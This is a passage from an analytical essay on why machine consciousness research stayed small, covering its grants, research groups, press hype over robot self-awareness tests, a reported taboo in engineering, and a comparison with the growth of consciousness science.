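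Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Linking Machine Intelligence to Consciousness* describes a more technical plan, in which Kanai's team would build neural networks that planned by using models of themselves and their surroundings, then measure how much the parts of each network affected one another. The team predicted that any system that could plan this way must have highly integrated information, the property that Tononi's Φ measures. The grant was $222,750 over three years, less than a third of the one for CRONOS.

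Other funders wanted a working product. CCRG's *Current Projects*, a page from Franklin's group in Memphis, names the Office of Naval Research and the Navy's personnel research laboratory as IDA's sponsors. The Navy needed IDA to assign sailors to jobs. Franklin also wanted it to model the mind, but some of the psychological features had to wait. In 2003 he listed features that his group had designed but not programmed, including a memory for recent events and a way of making practised actions automatic. His statement that they "await resources for coding and testing" is the most direct testimony that a shortage of money or staff held up a machine in this field.

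Sanz's reasons for wanting a conscious controller were practical too. In a paper supported by the Spanish grant, Sanz et al. (2007) argued that engineers and operators could no longer guarantee the robustness of systems such as electrical networks, and that the systems should take on some of this responsibility by modelling themselves. They also acknowledged a European grant called "Integrating Cognition, Emotion and Autonomy", so Sanz could also fund his work through grants for more conventional subjects.

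Nokia's sponsorship was looser. It employed Haikonen as Principal Scientist in cognitive technology, according to World Scientific's *Robots are becoming more human, but could they also become sentient*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel attended the Helsinki workshop. In *Machine Consciousness (report from the Nokia Workshop)* (2008), he was impressed that a large company took machine consciousness seriously at all, though Nokia did not seem to have put a great deal of resources into it.

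Neither of the two largest grants of the 2010s came from a charity or a customer. Verschure won his in open competition with other scientists, under the heading "The Human Mind and its complexity". An earlier ERC grant for consciousness science in Amsterdam was nearly the same size, at €2,344,800 according to CORDIS, so including a robot does not seem to have reduced Verschure's funding. His project combined the robot with brain research and had practical aims, which CORDIS says included tests with stroke patients and new technologies for rehabilitation.

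Kanai's Japanese project was bolder. JST's *Construction of artificial consciousness and its application in real life situations* promised "artificial systems that have conscious experience, intention and will", which clearly belongs in MC4. But the programme that funded it was for information systems that could work alongside people. In his final report, written in Japanese, Kanai says that two of the three teams worked mostly on recognising what people were doing and where they were. One system could tell an office from a toilet, partly by how sound echoed. The project included this work because people might come to feel that a machine that understood their behaviour was conscious. So a good share of the budget for artificial consciousness must have gone on work with sensors and Wi-Fi signals.

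### After CRONOS

The CRONOS grant ran out in April 2007, according to Conscious Robots' *CRONOS Project*, or in July, according to Gamez. Holland told the journalist Christine Evans-Pughe (*I think, therefore…*, 2009) that building the infrastructure had taken up most of the time. The team needed a robot, an internal model, and a way for the robot to look at the world and put what it saw into the model before they could "turn it loose" and see what it preferred to do. They reached that stage a year after the project officially ended.

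Unfortunately, the interesting experiments came last. Holland's team had to spend three years building what it wanted to study, whereas a team that studies an existing robot can publish in its first year. He told Evans-Pughe that they had met no insurmountable obstacles but still had "another mountain of engineering work" to do before SIMNOS, the simulated robot, had an idea of itself.

By then the team was breaking up. Rob Knight, who had built CRONOS, had started a robotics company in France. Gamez had finished his thesis. Holland was continuing the work on imagination with another doctoral student, Hugo Marques, and was looking for more support.

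He did find a new grant, but for a different purpose. ECCEROBOT ran from 2009 to 2011 with Knight's company and universities in Munich, Zurich and Belgrade as partners. Evans-Pughe calls it a €3 million grant, but *ECCEROBOT*, a copy of the EU's project data, lists €3 million as the total cost and €2,334,875 as the EU's share, which is still more than three times the CRONOS award. The project kept the humanlike body and the physics-based internal model, using them to predict and control movement. The project promised "some human-like cognitive features" in its official description, CORDIS's *Anthropomimetic robot with the inner human body structure and mechanisms*, which does not mention consciousness.

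This was a sensible decision, because the body was the part of CRONOS that had worked best. Holland compared it to sending a rocket to the Moon and discovering Teflon. Nobody knew how to control a robot with artificial muscles and tendons, so the new project also solved a problem that hindered the old one. Holland intended to return to machine consciousness once he had better models. Meanwhile, the team spent three more years on robotics and had to fit the experiments meant to test a theory of consciousness around that work.

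With a second grant for the same purpose, Holland could have run those experiments on a finished machine, with people who knew how it worked. The CRONOS grant instead paid for a robot body that roboticists could use. It also supported Gamez, who says in his later book that CRONOS began his work on consciousness, and who went on to write the field's main survey.

Later projects did not necessarily build on earlier ones. When Kanai's project ended, JST's evaluators credited it with launching artificial consciousness as a field of research. But when the project began, researchers in the field had already been holding meetings for fourteen years, and the field's first journal had closed. The evaluators may have been thinking of Japan, and assessments of this kind tend to be generous. Still, a similar panel would probably not credit a 2015 project with launching a better-established field such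 as speech recognition.

### Groups and meetings

Gamez's survey gives a fair idea of who the researchers were. Britain had the most, with Aleksander and Shanahan in different departments of Imperial College London and Holland's team at Essex. Chella worked in Palermo and Manzotti in Milan. Madrid had two groups at different universities, with Sanz in control engineering and Arrabales in computer science. Franklin was in Memphis, Haikonen in Helsinki, Ziemke in Skövde, Sweden, and Cotterill, who designed CyberChild, in Denmark. Most of these groups had one senior researcher and a few students or colleagues.

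Goertzel reported that the vast majority of people at the Helsinki workshop were computer scientists, engineers or philosophers. Participants talked a lot about brains, but only a few had a background in neuroscience.

The ten meetings that Gamez lists for 2001 to 2008 were held in ten different places across seven countries: Cold Spring Harbor, Skövde, Memphis, Birmingham, Turin, Antwerp, Hertfordshire, Lesvos, Washington and São Luís in Brazil. An eleventh, not on his list, was held in Helsinki. Some were attached to larger events, which matters more than the variety of places, since academic conferences normally move around even in strong fields. The 2005 symposium was part of the AISB convention, and the Helsinki workshop took place alongside the Finnish AI conference. Goertzel admitted that he probably would not have gone to Finland for the workshop alone; he also wanted to visit a company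 that made virtual worlds.

When the participants met, they had trouble getting to the details. Some thought that almost any machine that perceived, acted and controlled itself was conscious, while others thought consciousness required some form of self-reflection. Goertzel, who believes that everything is conscious to some degree, complained that such meetings "tend to get dominated by disagreements-on-the-basics". He would have liked to discuss whether the small capacity of human short-term memory is essential to reflective consciousness or only a quirk of the brain. A larger field could have held a session on that question for people who already agreed on the basics.

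Researchers readily used one another's tools despite the distance between them. Shanahan built his robot's neural network with software from Aleksander's laboratory. Holland and Goodman built their robot's internal model with a method that Linåker and Niklasson had developed in Skövde, and Ziemke's group used it too. Gamez made SpikeStream, the simulator he had written for CRONOS, free to download. The groups were therefore not completely isolated, but they lacked a shared machine or problem on which one group's improvement would have been useful to the next.

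### Posts and students

No university seems to have had a department of machine consciousness or offered a degree in it, so students took their doctorates in other subjects. Haikonen's 1999 dissertation came from the applied electronics laboratory of Helsinki University of Technology. Arrabales Moreno, in *Haikonen’s Doctoral Thesis*, calls it one of the first in the field. Haikonen later held an adjunct professorship in philosophy at the University of Illinois at Springfield, according to Conscious Robots' *Pentti O A Haikonen*. Gamez worked at Sussex in a centre for consciousness science and in the informatics department.

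Franklin's laboratory came closest to giving the research a permanent home. It was called the "Conscious" Software Research Group in 2003 and is now the Cognitive Computing Research Group. After the Navy's money ended, its members turned IDA into a broader model of the mind, LIDA, and the group still lists projects based on it. One determined professor with a secure post could evidently keep a line of research going for decades, but the work depended on him, and there was no larger institution to appoint a successor who would continue it.

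Nobody seems to have counted how many students stayed in the field. The careers that can be traced went in different directions. Carlos Hernández Corbato wrote a master's thesis under Sanz on adding consciousness to artificial systems. His CV, Hernandez (2024), shows that he moved on to a doctorate on "self-awareness patterns" in autonomous systems, helped found a company in Madrid, and then joined the cognitive robotics department at Delft. Arrabales moved into the field from more conventional areas of AI, and had been studying machine consciousness for only two years when he went to Helsinki.

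Hernández's topics became more conventional with each step. The reason may have been the need for a job in a robotics department, or an interest in robots that grew with learning more about them. A CV doesn't show why, and even if it did, one career would be too little evidence to generalize from.

### Cause or symptom?

The shortage of people is more a description of the field's marginality than an explanation for it, but it also caused problems. The field had a dozen or so small groups, so a single retirement or expired grant could end a whole approach, and there was rarely a second team to repeat an experiment.

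Lack of money is a more plausible explanation, but it may only have reflected the field's low standing. A reviewer who thought that a project to build a conscious robot was unlikely to succeed, or that nobody could tell if it did, would have been right to reject it. Those doubts would then have caused the lack of money.

The best evidence that lack of money was an independent cause would be a strong proposal that failed for reasons unrelated to its quality, or a promising researcher who left because there was no post. Goertzel, Arrabales and Evans-Pughe mention neither. Hundreds of applications to the Adventure Fund failed, as did 84 of the 92 in Cooper's competition, but no public record shows how many concerned machine consciousness. With success rates that low, good proposals on every subject must have failed. Unsuccessful applicants also seldom publicise their rejections, so the lack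 of reported cases does not show that funders treated the field fairly.

Groups that did get money offer another test of the explanation. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, Verschure's team produced more than 130 papers, some in leading journals such as Neuron and Nature Communications. That is a large number beside the 343 publications that Elamrani's search found for the whole of the 2010s. But most of the team's papers probably count as neuroscience, robotics or stroke research, which Elamrani's search would have missed. The grant paid for a successful laboratory without making the field of explicit machine consciousness research look much larger.

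Kanai's project made it easier to calculate Φ, which had been so difficult that Gamez had to use approximations. Kanai's team assumed that their measure of integration had a mathematical property called submodularity, a form of diminishing returns, which let them find the weakest division of a system without checking every possible one. Exact methods had worked only for systems of up to about 10 units. The new algorithm could handle about 100, and the team used it on recordings from monkeys' brains and released the software. This work required several years of funding for people with the right mathematical skills.

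Both cases suggest that a larger budget would have given the field more papers and better tools, but not that it would have changed what outsiders thought of the results. A faster way to calculate Φ is useful only to people who accept that Φ has something to do with consciousness, and outsiders could admire the stroke research from Verschure's laboratory without agreeing that his robot was conscious.

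Neural-network researchers in the 2000s were also few and scattered. Starting in 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research spent years funding regular meetings between Geoffrey Hinton and a small group of colleagues at different universities. The sums were modest by AI standards, but steady funding can help a small network achieve a great deal. Nobody gave machine consciousness researchers similar support. But Hinton's group also had standard tests they could use to show outsiders when an idea worked.

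## Hype and taboo

Two explanations of why the field stayed small concern its reputation. One is that researchers and reporters claimed too much, so other scientists stopped taking the field seriously. The other is that engineers could not safely talk about consciousness at all, however careful they were. People often treat these as one explanation. But damage from hype should have followed press coverage and fallen less on researchers who made modest claims, whereas a taboo would have given even modest researchers with no press coverage reason to worry.

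### The conscious robot in the news

The publicity for CRONOS began cautiously. The 2003 grant announcement, as carried by the news site Innovations Report, put "conscious" in quotation marks and promised only that the scientists would search the robot's "brain" for signs of consciousness. CORDIS dropped the quotation marks from its headline. Science Spot's *Here Comes HAL9000* named the story after the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blogger at Joho the Blog read about the grant in the Guardian and objected that it was a metaphysical error to suppose that consciousness consists of an internal representation of the world.

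Holland was careful when he spoke to specialists. In *Computation, cognition, and control*, his 2004 slides for a conference on brain-inspired systems, he asked how anyone would know whether the robot was conscious and answered, "I don't know." He offered Aleksander's axioms and Metzinger's constraints as possible starting points. He also quoted Metzinger's view that a machine with the right kind of self-model could suffer, and that serious academic research should therefore ban attempts to build one. In January 2006 he gave a talk called "Could We Build a Conscious Robot?" at NASA's Goddard space research centre. In the abstract, he asked whether a robot without language or company could have a consciousness that humans would understand, and whether being conscious would make it any more useful.

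Holland was bolder with the general public. In one talk he predicted that anyone under thirty would meet a conscious robot. Around 2017 a clip of the talk appeared on Conscious Entities, a philosophy of mind blog, where the blogger replied that many AI projects had started with similar confidence and then stalled. Holland answered in the comments that the talk was five years old and that the blogger had almost parodied his position. He then made a riskier prediction, that within three years all the major AI businesses would have machine consciousness teams working with real or virtual robots. He had just set up his own company, Conscious Machines.

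Holland's first prediction had about half a century to come true, so it could not have embarrassed him yet. The second seems to have been wrong, since no major AI company is known to have had such a team by 2020. But he made it in a comment on a blog, long after the years in which the field had failed to grow.

### A robot at the mirror

Junichi Takeno, a roboticist at Meiji University in Japan, made much stronger claims. Psychologists sometimes test an animal's self-awareness by secretly putting a mark on its face and seeing whether it uses a mirror to find the mark. *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition* (Takeno, 2008) describes a different test, in which a small Khepera robot imitated whatever moved in front of it. The robot's neural network counted how often its movements matched those of the robot in front of it, and a blue light came on at each match. Takeno compared three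 situations.

| What the robot faced | Rate of matching movements |
|---|---|
| Its own reflection | About 70% |
| A second robot that it controlled through cables | About 60% |
| A second robot running the same imitation program independently | About 50% |

The order makes sense because a reflection moves as the robot does, apart from small losses and disturbances in the infrared signal. A robot on cables receives the same commands, but its motors and the friction under its wheels differ slightly. An independent robot makes its own decisions. Takeno had the robot treat anything that scored 60 per cent or more as itself. The reflection always scored higher than the robot on cables, which he regarded as an extension of the first robot's body, so he declared mirror recognition a complete success.

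The "100%" in Takeno's title refers to his conclusion; the robot's success rate was 70 per cent. TechRadar's *Self-aware robot may help restore lost limbs* reported that an "artificially conscious robot" could recognise itself almost 100 per cent of the time. Staedter (2005), in *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness* for Discovery News, had already reported that the robot could tell its reflection from another robot that looked just like it. That was true of the independent robot Takeno tested, but he acknowledged that his robot could not tell itself from robots in general. If another robot followed its movements closely enough, his robot would classify the other as part of itself.

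In *The Self-Aware Robot*, a reply to the coverage, Takeno (2006) reported that more than 26,000 websites had carried the Discovery story within a couple of weeks. He used the attention to promise a "new AI" that would drive a car to safety if the driver passed out, interpret between languages, tell jokes, and look after old people who were alone. The experiment, which used two wheeled robots and a mirror, supported none of these promises. In *Can a robot pass the mirror test?*, Conscious Robots asked whether a robot that passed such a test would really be self-aware, so the claim was questioned within the field.

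Takeno said his robot had something to do with consciousness because he defined the origin of consciousness as consistency between cognition and behaviour and had built the robot's network to match. He cited another group's program that recognised a robot by its motion, but dismissed it as mere engineering that could not explain human consciousness. An outsider who did not share his definition would have seen two programs that detected matching movements.

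### Three robots and a pill

The best-known episode came in July 2015. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues adapted a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three robots each receive a pill that is either harmless or makes the robot unable to speak, and each has to work out which kind it got. The group used three Nao robots, humanoids about 58 centimetres tall.

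1. A person taps each robot on the head, which stands for giving it a pill. The experimenters have secretly muted two of the robots.
2. The person asks which pill they received. Each robot runs a program that tries to prove it did not get the silencing pill, and the proof fails for lack of information.
3. All three try to say "I don't know", but only one makes a sound.
4. That robot hears itself, records that it has spoken and tries the proof again. This time it succeeds, and the robot says, "Sorry, I know now!"

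The reasoning takes a single step of elementary logic. The robot knows that if it had taken the silencing pill, it would not have spoken afterwards. Once it knows that it spoke, it can conclude that it did not take the pill. The group did not try to model in detail how one recognises a voice as one's own, which is the part of the task a person would find interesting. In the simulated version, the programmers gave the robot the statement that it had spoken, and someone had to type the question a second time.

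Selmer Bringsjord, who led the work at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, included a section headed "Disclaimer". In it he said he did not believe any of his robots was self-conscious, because in his view real self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness, which a machine cannot have. He called them zombies that engineers could build to pass tests. Few authors in the field were so explicit, but the paper's title still described robots passing human tests of self-consciousness.

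The press mostly followed the title. CNN's *Human status, check!* (2015) presented the experiment as a milestone. The Robot Report's *Robot passes self awareness test* said that the robot "becomes self-aware" when it realises that it can talk. Bringsjord was partly responsible for this, since he demonstrated the test to reporters and, according to The Robot Report, said it proved that robots could achieve some degree of self-awareness. The same article mentioned that his team was not concerned with questions of consciousness. The Independent's *A robot has passed a self-awareness test* added that the roboticists knew the test was simple.

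Other researchers reacted within days. REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a post by a publicly funded Utrecht project on responsible intelligent systems, called the news stories "a gross exaggeration". To solve the puzzle, a robot needs well-known patterns of reasoning and a memory of what it has just said. REINS doubted that this kind of memory had much to do with self-consciousness. Even a robot that could observe its own reasoning would meet only one possible requirement for self-consciousness, and there might be others.

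Three years later Manzotti and Chella repeated the news coverage's exaggeration in the field's own literature. They listed the experiment among the important work on robot consciousness and wrote that the system had "passed human tests of self-consciousness", without mentioning Bringsjord's disclaimer.

### Did the publicity do any harm?

Many of the field's leading researchers made restrained claims. Franklin said he did not know how conscious his software was, and Shanahan acknowledged the advantages of conventional planning programs. Manzotti and Chella wrote in 2018 that nobody had claimed anything close to a feeling in an artefact. That is slightly too strong, given Takeno's "conscious robot" and Gamez's claim to have created a very limited consciousness. But most of the excitement concerned what future machines might do, and most people outside the field probably read the headlines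 rather than the papers.

Hype could have damaged the field's credibility with other engineers, and the Utrecht post shows how quickly experts could lose patience. For this to keep the field marginal, someone would have had to refuse a grant, reject a paper or choose another career because of the exaggeration, and no such case seems to be on record.

Holland's record after the 2003 headlines suggests that a researcher's career could survive publicity. Evans-Pughe remarked in 2009 that, disappointingly, "no conspicuously conscious form of machine life" had emerged from his laboratory, but by then Holland had won the larger grant for ECCEROBOT. The grant shows that a very public failure to build a conscious robot had not made him unfundable, though it was for robotics and so does not show that funders were still willing to pay for consciousness research. In 2010, according to the University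 of Essex's *Royal Academy award for Walking with Robots* (2010), he and four colleagues received a Royal Academy of Engineering medal for a project that introduced the public to advanced robotics. CRONOS went to the Science Museum in London.

AI research has recovered from much worse setbacks. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. Interest in neural networks collapsed about a decade later and revived in the 1980s. The British government cut its support for AI after a damning review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, but ten years later it started a large computing programme that included AI. Disappointment cost AI researchers money for years at a time, but it did not make their subject permanently marginal.

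Hype might still have done more lasting harm to machine consciousness than to AI. AI researchers recovered their reputation by producing programs that worked, and people who had mocked the early predictions could see the results. Takeno and Bringsjord could not vindicate a claim about self-awareness this way, because a better robot would have raised the same doubts. A small field also has fewer other results to offset an embarrassing one, and anyone who had heard of machine consciousness only through the Nao story had nothing else to judge the field by.

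This makes it plausible that hype did harm, but the timing limits how much hype can explain. Few publications appeared before the 2003 grant, and output doubled in the 2010s, the decade of the Nao test. Hype may have made outsiders less willing to take an interest, but it could not have caused their initial indifference.

### The C-word

The main source on the taboo is Hod Lipson, who now directs a robotics laboratory at Columbia University. In *Curious About Consciousness?*, a 2019 interview, he told Quanta Magazine that people in robotics and AI used to call consciousness "the C-word" because they were not allowed to touch it. In *‘Consciousness’ in robots was once taboo. Now it’s the last word*, a 2023 New York Times article reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, he recalled the advice he received as an assistant professor at Cornell in the early 2000s: "Don't talk about the c-word; you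 won't get tenure." He said that at first he had to disguise the topic.

An American assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and normally has to leave if the university refuses. Senior colleagues and outside experts, mostly from the candidate's own discipline, make the decision. A young engineer who believed they disliked machine consciousness had a strong reason to avoid the subject or call it something else, even if nobody was ever refused tenure for working on it.

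Lipson could study machine consciousness under the name "self-modeling", and engineers could admire the work without having any opinion about consciousness. "Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling", which his group published in *Science* in 2006, describes a four-legged robot that was not given the shape of its own body. The robot moved around, recorded how its sensor readings changed and built a stick-figure simulation of itself, which it kept correcting. It then used the simulation to work out how to walk. It could also detect damage and find a new way of moving.

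Holland was working on nearly the same idea at the same time. He and Rodney Goodman opened *Robots with internal models* (2003) by saying that they were engineers who would like to build a conscious machine, and cheerfully admitted that they might know very little about consciousness. Lipson, who won tenure, avoided the word "consciousness", but Holland used it openly and won a large grant. Their positions may explain much of the difference. Holland was a senior lecturer in Britain, which has no American-style tenure decision, and he applied to a fund that wanted risky ideas.

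Lipson's disguise may even have improved his research, because he could not rely on interest in consciousness and had to show that a self-model was useful. He later defined self-awareness as the ability to simulate oneself, and measured a robot's self-model against the kind engineers normally write by hand. Few projects in the explicit machine consciousness programme had such a clear standard of comparison. In 2019 his group had a robot arm make 1,000 random movements over about 30 hours and learn from them where its tip would go. The arm could then put balls in a cup and write with a marker without training for either task. When the group replaced one part with a deformed version, the tip ended up about 16 centimetres from where the model predicted, instead of within 4. The arm detected the change and corrected its model with only a tenth as much practice as it had first needed.

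Relabelling made the field look smaller in a keyword search, and it also meant that the explicit programme lost credit for some results that might have impressed other engineers. A student who liked the four-legged robot had no reason to look up Aleksander or Franklin, and a reviewer who approved of the paper had no reason to think better of machine consciousness.

It is hard to know how often researchers hid their interest in machine consciousness, because those who succeeded left little evidence. Franklin's group dropped "Conscious" from its name, but may only have done so because its later work was broader. Holland had a sound engineering reason for turning to movement control. Bringsjord and Takeno, meanwhile, put self-consciousness and self-awareness in their titles.

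### How strong was the taboo?

Other researchers support parts of Lipson's account. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, said in an interview in *Google at NeurIPS 2019* (2019) that consciousness had been "a bit of a taboo" in many scientific communities, but that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists had made progress on it over the previous two decades. In a later set of slides, he wrote that consciousness was no longer taboo in cognitive neuroscience, which leaves open whether it was still taboo in engineering. Takeno complained in 2008 of a "strong mental resistance" to describing human consciousness in physical and mathematical terms. He attributed this resistance to the belief that people are fundamentally different from machines.

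Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, described something milder than a taboo. In the summary of his 2007 handbook chapter, *Artificial intelligence and consciousness*, he says that consciousness is only marginally relevant to AI because most researchers think other problems are more pressing. He thought AI had contributed little to the study of consciousness because almost everyone would rather work on "better defined, less controversial problems". The word "controversial" suggests some avoidance, but he mostly describes people who were busy with other work and may have neglected consciousness even without a taboo.

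There was certainly no general ban. Takeno lists a best-paper award at a 2005 conference on applied AI for a paper whose title began "Conscious Robot". NASA invited Holland to speak. Bringsjord and colleagues thank the US Navy, the US Air Force and IBM for supporting their work. They took it to a well-established conference on robots and human communication. McDermott himself had written a book proposing a computational theory of consciousness.

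Most of these people had secure posts, as one would expect if the taboo worked mainly through hiring and promotion. Takeno was a professor in his fifties, and Bengio was already famous when he published the paper "The Consciousness Prior" in 2017. But established researchers also get more speaking invitations and more calls from journalists, so the pattern would probably look similar without a taboo. Gamez and Arrabales are exceptions who worked openly on machine consciousness as doctoral students.

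Lipson's testimony also has the usual weaknesses of recollection. He was describing events from more than fifteen years earlier, after he had succeeded, and a forbidden subject makes a good story for an interviewer. He did not name the people who warned him, and since he got tenure, nobody can tell whether they were right. He was doing little to disguise the subject by 2007, when he gave a TED talk called "Building 'self-aware' robots". But he had little reason to invent the warning, and the *Science* title fits what he says he did. People who heard the same advice and chose another subject could settle the matter, but nobody seems to have looked for them.

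Press coverage of conscious robots probably did not start the taboo, since Lipson places the warning in the early 2000s, before most of the episodes that made headlines. He told Quanta that his colleagues considered the subject "too fluffy" because nobody knew what "consciousness" meant, and that they saw themselves as serious people. Takeno also blamed the lack of a definition, and added that researchers doubted they would make a major finding early on. On both accounts, the taboo grew out of the difficulty of defining consciousness and showing results. The warning to a young engineer may therefore have been sensible, since a tenure committee would have asked what the work had achieved, and in the early 2000s nobody in the field had a good way to answer.

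## How consciousness science grew with some of the same handicaps

Consciousness science grew despite the lack of a definition and the hard problem, so these two handicaps are not enough to keep a field small. The neuroscientists and psychologists who study consciousness in humans and animals have no agreed definition of it and have not explained why brain activity comes with experience. Their subject also used to have a bad reputation. The field's main society, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, dates from 1994, and the number of publications a year has since risen tenfold, according to *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022). The survey's attendance figures imply that about 340 people went to the society's 2018 conference. In 2015, a year after the *International Journal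 of Machine Consciousness* stopped, Oxford University Press launched *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in partnership with the society.

### Disagreement among the experts

Francken and colleagues put 22 questions to people at the 2018 and 2019 conferences and analysed the answers of 166 who said they studied consciousness. They looked for questions on which more than 75 per cent leaned the same way, and found only one among the eleven general questions. It concerned Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white basement.

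| Question | "Definitely" or "probably" yes |
|---|---|
| Does Mary learn something new when she first sees colour? | 89.6% |
| Once we have explained all functions and behaviour, will something about consciousness be left out? | 67.5% |
| Could we have a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness? | 67.3% |
| Could machines have consciousness? | 67.1% |
| Do we experience more than we have cognitive access to? | 60.6% |
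| Does consciousness require higher-order states, such as thoughts about one's own perceptions? | 34.5% |

Researchers disagree about whether people can experience something without having access to it, so two laboratories could both study "consciousness" and measure different things. For example, people who see a grid of twelve letters for an instant often feel that they saw them all, but can name only about four. A researcher who accepts experience without access can say that they experienced the other eight, while one who rejects it will probably say that they did not.

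Two-thirds of the respondents thought machines could be conscious, and two-thirds thought a full account of functions and behaviour would leave something out, so at least a third must have believed both. Manzotti and Chella had argued that anyone who accepts the hard problem must conclude that robots will never be conscious, but many experts evidently did not draw that conclusion. Francken and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two answers, though they acknowledge that respondents may have understood the question about functions differently.

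By 2018, most people in this sample did not think machine consciousness was impossible. They may still have thought research on it was premature or should be left to others. They had chosen to attend a conference on consciousness and fill in a questionnaire, so they may not represent the whole field, let alone neuroscience.

More time and money have not produced agreement. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, describe a field in "uneasy stasis". They cite a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and an analysis by Yaron and colleagues in which only 15 per cent of experiments challenged a theory and only 7 per cent were designed to test more than one. In an updated version of the database behind that analysis, 239 experiments supported global workspace theory and 56 challenged it, while 125 supported integrated information theory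 and 10 challenged it. These theories make conflicting predictions about which parts of the brain matter, so the lopsided counts probably reflect how researchers choose and interpret experiments more than how the brain works.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is harsher about his field's progress in *We Consciousness Researchers Have Failed You*, a 2026 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, but he does not blame the lack of a definition. He thinks researchers are all trying to explain the same thing, the stream of experience that begins when we wake from a dreamless sleep. He attributes the large number of theories to the field's poverty, since proposing a theory costs nothing. Hoel is seeking money for his own research institute, so he has a reason to prefer this explanation. His view is also compatible with the survey, since people can roughly agree on what they want to explain and still disagree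 about what counts as an instance of it.

### Asking people what they saw

Consciousness scientists could do experiments without settling any of this because the people they studied could talk. In a typical experiment, a volunteer watches a screen where a faint pattern appears repeatedly. The experimenter sets the contrast so that the volunteer notices the pattern about half the time. A scanner or electrodes record her brain activity, and after each appearance she says whether she saw the pattern. Since the pattern never changes, a consistent difference between the recordings for "seen" and "unseen" is probably related to her awareness of it.

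Another method is masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that people often miss the first. The respondents in the conference survey had used many such methods and had no clear favourite. They agreed much more on how to measure conscious perception. When Francken and colleagues asked them to rank the three best measures, 97 included a simple report of whether the person had seen the stimulus, and 48 put it first. Measures that relied on people's own reports received 263 rankings, compared with 151 for more objective measures, such as whether people could tell two stimuli apart.

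The value of asking people to report what they experience is clearest in blindsight, which LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) describe in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study*. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz added what he called "commentary keys", which patients pressed after each guess to show whether they had consciously seen the stimulus or were going on something else. Without the keys, the correct guesses would have looked like ordinary sight.

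In some blindsight experiments, patients pressed keys to report whether they were aware of a stimulus they had responded to. Shanahan's robot turned away from a red cylinder but had no such keys. Adding them would not have helped show whether it was aware of the cylinder, because its designers would have decided, by programming or training, what made it press them.

Reports from humans have problems too. Saying "I saw it" takes brain activity, which shows up in the recordings alongside whatever made the person aware. About two-thirds of the conference respondents thought experiments could separate the two. Sceptics of blindsight also suspected that the patients saw the stimuli dimly and called this "not seeing". To test this, researchers compared blindsight with ordinary vision at the limit of visibility and found the two differed in kind.

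Researchers can make progress in arguments like this, and consciousness scientists have used experiments to discard some ideas. One popular hypothesis tied consciousness to brain waves at about 40 cycles a second, but Cleeremans and colleagues report that researchers have since found substantial evidence against it.

Larger questions have been harder to settle. *'Outlandish' competition seeks the brain's source of consciousness* (Reardon, 2019) describes a contest between global workspace theory and integrated information theory, in which six laboratories would test more than 500 people. Global workspace theory predicted sudden activity at the front of the brain when someone became aware of an image, while integrated information theory predicted steady activity at the back. Dehaene and Tononi, who championed the two theories, registered their predictions in advance and let others collect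 and interpret the data. The results did not fully match either theory, and the experiments had not tested either theory's central claims.

The comparison therefore weakens the claim that a field needs an agreed definition, because consciousness researchers could work with an agreed kind of measurement instead. It strengthens the claim that machine consciousness research suffered from having no agreed test. It also limits how much of that field's marginal status the hard problem can explain, since researchers could study how the brain differs between seeing something and missing it without solving that problem. But their method depends on subjects whose reports are already evidence of experience.

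### Patients who could not answer

Hospitals gave consciousness scientists another advantage. After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes but never respond, and their families and doctors want to know whether they are aware of anything. To test for this, the neurologist Marcello Massimini and colleagues send a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex, record the electrical response with electrodes on the scalp, and calculate how varied its patterns are. A highly varied response suggests that the person is conscious. Researchers could first try the method on people whose condition they knew, such as healthy volunteers who were awake or under anaesthetic.

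The test came from integrated information theory but does not measure Φ, and Cleeremans and colleagues point out that its results also fit global workspace theory. A doctor can therefore use it without believing either theory, which was not true of Kanai's faster way to calculate Φ.

Funders seem to have distinguished between research on states of consciousness and research on its contents. Hoel looked at the 103,280 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 2007 and 2017. Twelve concerned states, which include sleep, coma and anaesthesia, and only five concerned contents, such as why a person sees one thing and misses another. Michel, Beck and colleagues (2019) say in *Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness* that people often mistakenly think researchers working on attention, memory and perception already cover the contents of consciousness.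 Machine consciousness research faced the same assumption about robotics and cognitive psychology.

This supports the explanation that machine consciousness researchers built too few things that people needed. Verschure's project, their best-funded before 2020, was also the one that worked with stroke patients. But medical use cannot be the whole reason consciousness science grew, since much of that field's research on perception has no immediate application.

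### A Nobel laureate takes an interest

Scientists once avoided consciousness at least as firmly as Lipson's colleagues in engineering did. In 1913 the psychologist John Watson proposed that psychology should study only observable stimuli and responses, and his followers, the behaviourists, kept subjective experience out of experimental psychology for much of the next half-century. When Francis Crick took up the subject in the late 1980s, consciousness studies still seemed "downright unscientific", according to *Francis Crick, cross-worlds influencer* (Aicardi, 2016).

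Crick had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, so studying consciousness posed little risk to his career. In 1990 he and Koch proposed looking for the "neural correlates" of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with being aware of something. This gave neuroscientists a respectable way to describe research on consciousness. *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness* (2022) suggests that they could now apply for funding without proposing to tackle subjective experience directly, which had been "career-limiting".

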